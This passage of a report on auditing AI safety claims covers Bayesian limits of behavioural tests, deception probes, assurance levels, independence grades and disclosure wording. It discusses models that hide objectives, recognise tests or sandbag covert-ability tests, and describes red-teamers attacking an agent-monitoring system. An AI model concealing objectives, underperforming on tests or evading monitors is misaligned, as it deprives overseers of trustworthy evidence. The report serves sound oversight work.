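3. Its test record would then be the same as that of a model with no such objective.
4. So a clean test record cannot establish that the objective is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu's objection to testing concerns only high-stakes claims, and they accept that it is often adequate for others. For example, if a model helps a tester make a weapon, that proves it has the ability, and repeated tests can measure bias. They found high-stakes claims in laws and guidelines from many countries, and compared the access each text presumes with the access outside evaluators can usually get. In each of their seven main cases, outsiders lacked the access to check at least one claim, although these ratings are Seth and Sankarapu's own judgements.

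The best reply is that tests can still be informative without being conclusive. How much a clean record tells us depends on how likely a model with a hidden objective would be to pass. Let H mean that the model has one and C that its record is clean. If a model without a hidden objective always passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | C) = P(C | H) P(H) / [P(C | H) P(H) + 1 − P(H)]

Suppose we put the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 5% before testing. If a model with a hidden objective would always conceal it, then P(C | H) = 1 and the chance after a clean record is still 5%, as Seth and Sankarapu's argument implies. If it would reveal the objective half the time, the chance falls to about 2.6%, and if it would reveal it nine times in ten, to about 0.5%.

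Evidence that models are bad at concealment makes a clean test record more valuable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has this structure. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the new ones and tests of their behaviour.

This reply is sound for a claim of low risk, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models might be better at covert action than it believes and might recognise tests more often. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of covert ability, since these are behavioural tests too. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues similarly accepted that the risk was low, but not that anyone had ruled out misalignment.

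Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a property from a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators do not have under current rules. A probe also learns from known examples of deception, so it could miss a kind that nobody has collected. Seth and Sankarapu say such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

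### Which claims need more than a log

An auditor should work out what access each claim requires before agreeing to check it. Here are seven claims that a company like the one in the example might make:

| Claim | Can an outsider recompute it from the log? | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 10,000 logged answers have the label "harmful" | Yes | Nothing |
| The log contains every answer | No | The list of requests, a count from another system, and staff who can explain any gaps |
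| The model gives harmful answers to 0.3% of the test requests | Only if the log is complete and the labels are right | The same version of the model, and people to label its answers |
| The company did not train the model on the test requests | No | Training records |
| The company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent | No | Permission to attack the monitoring system from inside |
| AI has not doubled the speed of the company's research | No | Scores of unreleased models, computing records and interviews with staff |
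| The model has no hidden objective | No | The model's internals and training records, which may still not settle the question |

Recounting the log can settle only the first claim, which interests the public least. Rerunning the requests could reveal the 100 harmful answers among the timeouts, but it requires the exact version of the model that the company tested. Companies often update or retire their models, so the auditor should ask the company to keep a copy of that version.

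Checking claims about safeguards often requires access to people and internal systems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March 2026, also over three weeks, with a similar result. An auditor given only a file of past alerts could not have learned what the monitoring missed.

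Seth and Sankarapu suggest comparing a model's internals before and after a stage of training to see what the training changed. An auditor cannot make that comparison if the company has deleted the earlier version, so a regulator or customer who will want the comparison needs to ask the company, before training begins, to keep that version.

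## Setting and reporting the level of independence an AI audit needs

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary commitments that President Trump unveiled. One was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A firm that spent an afternoon rerunning the 0.3% calculation and a team that spent a year inside the company could both claim to fit that description. Anyone commissioning an audit needs a more exact way to state what they want.

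### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits by how much confidence they justify. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combines a length of time, a depth of access and a degree of independence.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Auditor's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Finds glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's own statements | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
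| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, interviews with staff | Finds carelessness and cherry-picked results, but may miss deliberate concealment | Also waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company, income from several clients, and disclosed terms of engagement |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, training data, and authority to examine anything | Finds most concealment, but not the most sophisticated deception | Also payment from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports |
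| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs throughout, and inspections at short notice | Finds deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several separately selected teams, probably with government involvement |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be practical by the middle of the year, and said AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including unpublished data and staff interviews. But METR was answering one question about the speed of research, while AAL-2 covers a company's practices more broadly.

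The levels apply to a whole company because a correct finding about one system can support a false conclusion about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The company in the example might also sell a version of its chat model to one large customer without the usual filters. If an audit correctly confirmed a rate of 0.3% for the public version, a reader could still wrongly assume that rate applied to everything the company sells.

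Each level combines several properties, so a single number can hide a weakness in one of them. A government team that had three weeks and could only query the model would be more independent than AAL-1 requires, but its limited access would keep it at AAL-1. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests to confirm that staff ran them as described. If the auditors also reuse the company's scorer, they will repeat its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues call for teams with "no shared dependencies" at AAL-4, but a list of what the auditor and the company share would be useful at every level.

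### Confirming a result or testing the claim another way

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes two ways of checking a safety claim. In a confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's own assessment. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or consider whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, outsiders test the claim with methods of their own choosing, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards. (The Forum also describes outside specialists who add to a developer's own capacity, but their job is usually not to check a claim.)

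A firm that sends the company's 10,000 requests to the model again and runs the company's scorer on the answers is confirming the 0.3% rate. It might discover that staff used the wrong model settings or that small changes in wording alter the rate, but not that the scorer misses two harmful answers in three. A methodology review could raise that possibility, since reviewers would ask whether the scorer's labels match people's judgements. But a review on paper cannot catch a fault that appears only when the tests run, so the two kinds of confirmation work best together.

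A firm that writes its own requests and has people judge the answers is testing robustness, which is close to the change of method that Littlewood and Miller found so valuable in theory. But a different result can be hard to interpret. If the firm finds a rate of 1.5%, the company can reply that the firm's requests were harder. It makes sense to confirm the published figure first and then test the claim differently, so that a mistake in the original calculation isn't mistaken for a difference between the tests. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous levels of ability, and that models near those levels may benefit from both steps.

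The Forum presents outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement, because internal teams know their own systems best. It disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about access. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", whereas they want auditors to be able to look further when something concerns them.

It matters a great deal who decides what access is necessary. The Forum's members are the companies being audited, so they have an interest in defining it narrowly, although they also have real secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

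### Grading the auditor, the components and the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander leave depth of access aside and grade only independence. An audit receives three numbers from 0 to 3. P is for the auditor's principal, meaning whoever controls the auditor. S is for the substrate, their word for the technical components on which a system depends, and it rises as the auditor and the system share fewer of them. E is for the evidence. The overall grade g is the lowest of the three:

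g = min(P, S, E)

The evidence grades are the four levels described earlier, from the system's own account to records from attested hardware. The other two scales are as follows:

| Grade | Principal (P) | Shared components (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, prompts, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, under the same managers | A different version of the model, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting |
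| 2 | A separate organisation that the company engages and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud service |
| 3 | An auditor appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No shared trained model, a separate route to the data, and components that others can verify |

If either side withholds details of its components, S cannot exceed 1. AI systems may gather evidence for the audit, but a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

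Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote this scheme for AI agents. It also fits the invented example if the "system" includes everything that produced the 0.3%, which means the chat model, the scorer, the counting program and the log. Here are three ways to check the figure, with a reason for each grade:

| Check | P | S | E | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer writes a second program | 0. The engineer is reviewing the engineer's own work | 0. The check relies on the same scorer's labels and reads them with the same tools | 1. The chat model cannot edit the log, but the company can | 0 |
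| The company hires an outside firm, which reruns the company's program | 2. The firm is separate, but the company engages and pays it | 0. The program, the scorer and the tools are all the company's | 1. The firm reads the same log | 0 |
| A public body appoints and pays an auditor, who writes a new program, has people label the answers, and compares the log with hashes that an outside witness received during the test | 3. The company has no say over appointment or pay, and the law gives the auditor access | 2. The auditor uses no shared model and its own tools, but the company's logging program still supplies the records | 2. The company cannot change the log unnoticed once the witness has its hash, but could have invented answers earlier | 2 |

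The engineer's 0 for shared components is justified, even though the second program contains none of the first one's code. The company published a rate of harmful answers, and both programs rely entirely on the same scorer to determine which answers are harmful. If the company had claimed only that the log has 30 lines labelled "harmful", the verifier would just be checking the labels, and would get a 1 for sharing tools and hosting.

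For the same reason, the public auditor's grade depends on the labels. If the auditor had written a new counting program but kept the scorer's labels, S and the overall grade would both fall to 0, despite the public appointment and the witnessed log. Labels from another vendor's model would keep S at 2. To reach 3, the auditor would need to get the data separately, which it could do by sending the requests itself.

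### Two modelled audits of a duplicate invoice

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what their grades would imply for the invoice-checking agent mentioned earlier. Suppose the agent has missed a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. Provided that the records contain the fault, the chance that an audit brings it to light is

P(found and reported) = P(auditor catches it) × P(auditor reports it)

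They compared two audits:

- **An outside firm that uses the audited system's model family.** Its grades are (2, 0, 2). It catches the duplicate 9.9% of the time and reports 90% of what it catches, so the result is 0.099 × 0.9, or 8.9%.
- **An internal team with separate components and attested evidence.** Its grades are (1, 3, 3). A program with fixed rules always catches the duplicate, but the team reports only 60% of what it catches, so the result is 1 × 0.6, or 60%.

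Ghanem and Al-Bander state that these inputs are assumed rather than measured, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for any real system. The 9.9% comes from assuming that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses have a common cause. If that share ranged from 80% to 95%, the outside firm's result would lie between about 4.5% and 17.6%. The 60% is the assumed chance that an internal team reports what it finds. The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would get a perfect score for catching faults.

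The comparison uses assumed numbers to illustrate an argument. Under these assumptions, the outside firm would do better only if the internal team withheld more than 91% of its findings. The argument is persuasive when the main doubt is whether the checker can detect the fault, but in Gujarat the doubt was whether auditors would report honestly. A buyer should ask which failure is more likely in their case, because separate components don't help if an auditor notices the problem and chooses not to report it.

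### Is the lowest grade a good summary?

The argument for taking the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. An auditor under the company's control may sign any report, an auditor with the system's blind spots will miss what the system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. Averaging the grades would hide the weak point. For example, a regulator's auditor who uses the company's own model to check the company's unsupported account has grades of (3, 0, 0). The average of 1 suggests some assurance even though the lowest grade is 0.

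Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 possible combinations. They compared each summary with the modelled chance of detecting whichever fault the audit handled worst. The lowest grade overstated an audit's protection in 27% of combinations, and the average overstated it in 92%. Multiplying the three grades together overstated it in 16% but understated it in 34%, compared with 23% for the lowest grade. So the lowest-grade rule overstates protection much less often than an average does, but so do other cautious rules. The test also relies on the same declared inputs as the invoice figures.

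A more basic objection is that we have no reason to treat a 2 for the principal as equivalent to a 2 for evidence. Suppose we split grade 1 for the principal into "same department" and "another department", and move every higher grade up by one. An audit graded (2, 3, 3) would become (3, 3, 3), and its overall grade would rise from 2 to 3 although nothing about the audit had changed.

This matters when a grade is used as a pass mark. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a provisional minimum of (2, 2, 2) for high-risk systems. Their internal team, graded (1, 3, 3), fails it, even though in their model the team detects and reports its worst fault 51.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for an audit that only just passes. They describe the minimums as placeholders until someone has tested auditors on planted faults.

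The grades within a scale are also coarse. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. The scale for the principal has no grade that clearly separates this arrangement from METR's, which involves no fee, so readers need the facts of the arrangement as well as its grade.

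None of the three scales covers interpretation, which is the most serious gap for an AI audit. Suppose the publicly appointed auditor asks the company's engineer what "harmful" means, and the people who label the answers therefore leave out the 45 "partly harmful" ones. The audit keeps its grade of 2 and confirms the 0.3%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a software inventory would not list a mistake in the specification that both sides share. Missing records do not lower the grade either.

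An audit report should therefore give all three numbers, state what the records leave out, and name whoever decided what the specification means. Someone other than the party under audit should assign the grades. When Joel Hillier graded Certisyn's own register at 2 for both principal and evidence, he noted that a self-assigned grade is itself a self-review.

### Matching independence to the claim

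This table combines the three proposals with the results of the experiments on shared errors. Its requirements are minimums and a starting point for a contract. No law or standard prescribes these combinations.

| Claim | Stakes | Who checks | What must be separate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The log contains 30 answers labelled 'harmful'" | Low. Staff use the number to track progress | The same author will do | The code, which the author tests with planted errors | The company's log |
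| The same claim | Moderate. A payment to a supplier depends on it | A second author, whom the buyer accepts | Also the reading of the specification | The log, matched to the list of requests, with reasons for any gaps |
| "The model gives harmful answers to 0.3% of test requests" | High. Schools decide whether to use the model | An outside organisation that can publish without the company's approval | Also the labels, from people who have not seen the scorer's | A witnessed log, or answers to requests that the auditor sends |
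| "Our safeguards stop people getting help with biological weapons" | Very high. A failure could kill many people | An auditor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Also the test methods and any AI model used as a checker | Versions with and without safeguards, internal records, interviews, and unannounced repeats of some tests |
| "We are not secretly training a more capable model" | Very high, with a strong motive to deceive | Several teams with government backing | Also the teams' tools, from the company's and from each other's | Attested hardware and full records of computing power, which nobody can yet supply reliably |
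| "The model has no hidden objective" | Very high | As for the claim about weapons | Behavioural tests and separate methods that examine the model's internals | The model's internals and training records, which can support a probability but not a proof |

A second reading of the specification is in the second row because it takes little work and can change the answer severalfold. An outside organisation is needed when a wrong answer would benefit the company and harm people outside it.

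The same claim can move down the table, and need a more independent audit, when more depends on it. An internal count of labelled answers needs little protection, but if a regulator adopts 0.3% as the limit for releasing a model, people have a reason to dispute every choice about what to count.

### Cost, confidentiality and scarce experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue. A firm with ten employees would have good reason to object to the cost, but the objection is weak coming from a company of that size.

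A small firm can still address the largest doubts cheaply. At one answer a minute, labelling all 10,000 answers by hand takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. Labelling a few hundred takes about a day. Paying for hand labelling is more useful than paying an outside firm to rerun the counting program.

Confidentiality problems are harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, in a secure environment that also stops the company from watching the tests. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

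Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her objection is a good reason to let someone outside the company decide disputed redactions, but a weaker reason to reject embedded evaluators, because the alternative is often an outsider who sees much less.

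Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns of another drawback to embedding, which is that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it difficult to criticise them. But he also told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. A team that never works in the building could repeat a random share of the embedded team's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

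Evaluators are also short of time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed to five days for OpenAI's Astra model, reduced the scope of its work and received four. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard", so SecureBio's time fell far short of even a modest benchmark. An evaluator with so little time should narrow its conclusion, because a few days may be enough to find a dangerous ability but are rarely enough to show that a model lacks one.

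Strict rules on conflicts of interest can exclude everyone qualified to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and many such experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. This compromise is reasonable for a narrow technical test, as long as someone without the conflict decides what the results mean.

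They also note that auditors in other industries often treat getting 10% or 15% of their yearly fees from one client as a threat to independence. With so few frontier developers, AI auditors might need a higher limit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, much like Siegel-Singh's pool, that the developers would pay for and the Frontier Model Forum would set up. However, if the Forum also chose the assessors, the developers would still be choosing their own assessors as a group.

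### What a report can honestly state

"Independently verified" tells a reader almost nothing about how a check was made. A sentence or two can state who did what. In these examples the company is describing its own figure, and the letters stand for names and numbers it would fill in:

| Kind of check | Wording |
|---|---|
| Separate code, same author | "The author of our counting program wrote a second program that shares no code with it. Both found 30 answers labelled 'harmful' in our log of 10,000. Nobody checked the labels." |
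| Second language, same author | "The same author repeated the count in another programming language. Nobody else interpreted the specification." |
| Second author, same company | "A colleague wrote a second program from the specification, without seeing the first program or its result. Both used our scorer's labels." |
| AI reviewer | "Model X reviewed the program and reported no serious fault. On programs with known faults, it caught A% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged B% of the correct ones." |
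| Outside firm, company's program | "Firm Y, which we chose and paid, reran our program on our log and got the same result. It did not assess our method." |
| Outside firm, its own method | "Firm Y, which we chose and paid, sent its own requests and had people judge the answers. It found a rate of C%. We had no right to block its report." |
| Publicly appointed auditor, witnessed log | "Auditor Z, whom a public body appointed and paid, used its own program and labels. The log matches hashes that an outside witness received during the test. This does not show that the log is complete." |

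In the first three cases, the company should avoid the word "independent" and say "separately coded", which is accurate. If an AI reviewer's error rates have not been measured, the company should say so.

The wording needs supporting facts. A Canadian government guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks for enough information to let others judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. For a check on a safety claim, the report should disclose:

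1. The exact claim, and the version and settings of the model it covers.
2. Who wrote the system and the verifier, who decided what the specification means, and what each of them had seen of the others' work.
3. Who chose, paid and directed the checker, who could end the work or block the report, and what else the checker receives from the company.
4. Which components both sides used, including AI models, reference answers and data connectors.
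5. Who kept the records, who could have changed them, and what is missing from them.
6. The dates of access, anything the company refused to show, and whether the conclusion depends on redacted material.
7. How many cases the checker compared, how it chose them, and its rates of missed faults and false alarms if anyone has measured them.
8. Which changes to the model or its safeguards would make the conclusion out of date.

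SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why versions and dates belong on the list. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. It tested several variants, including one without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse. An early version of that variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. A report that said only that the model "refused all requests" would be wrong about the early version without filters.

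Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse when the conditions it depends on change. If the company in the example replaces its safety filter a week after the audit, it should label the 0.3% as a result for the old version until someone repeats the test.
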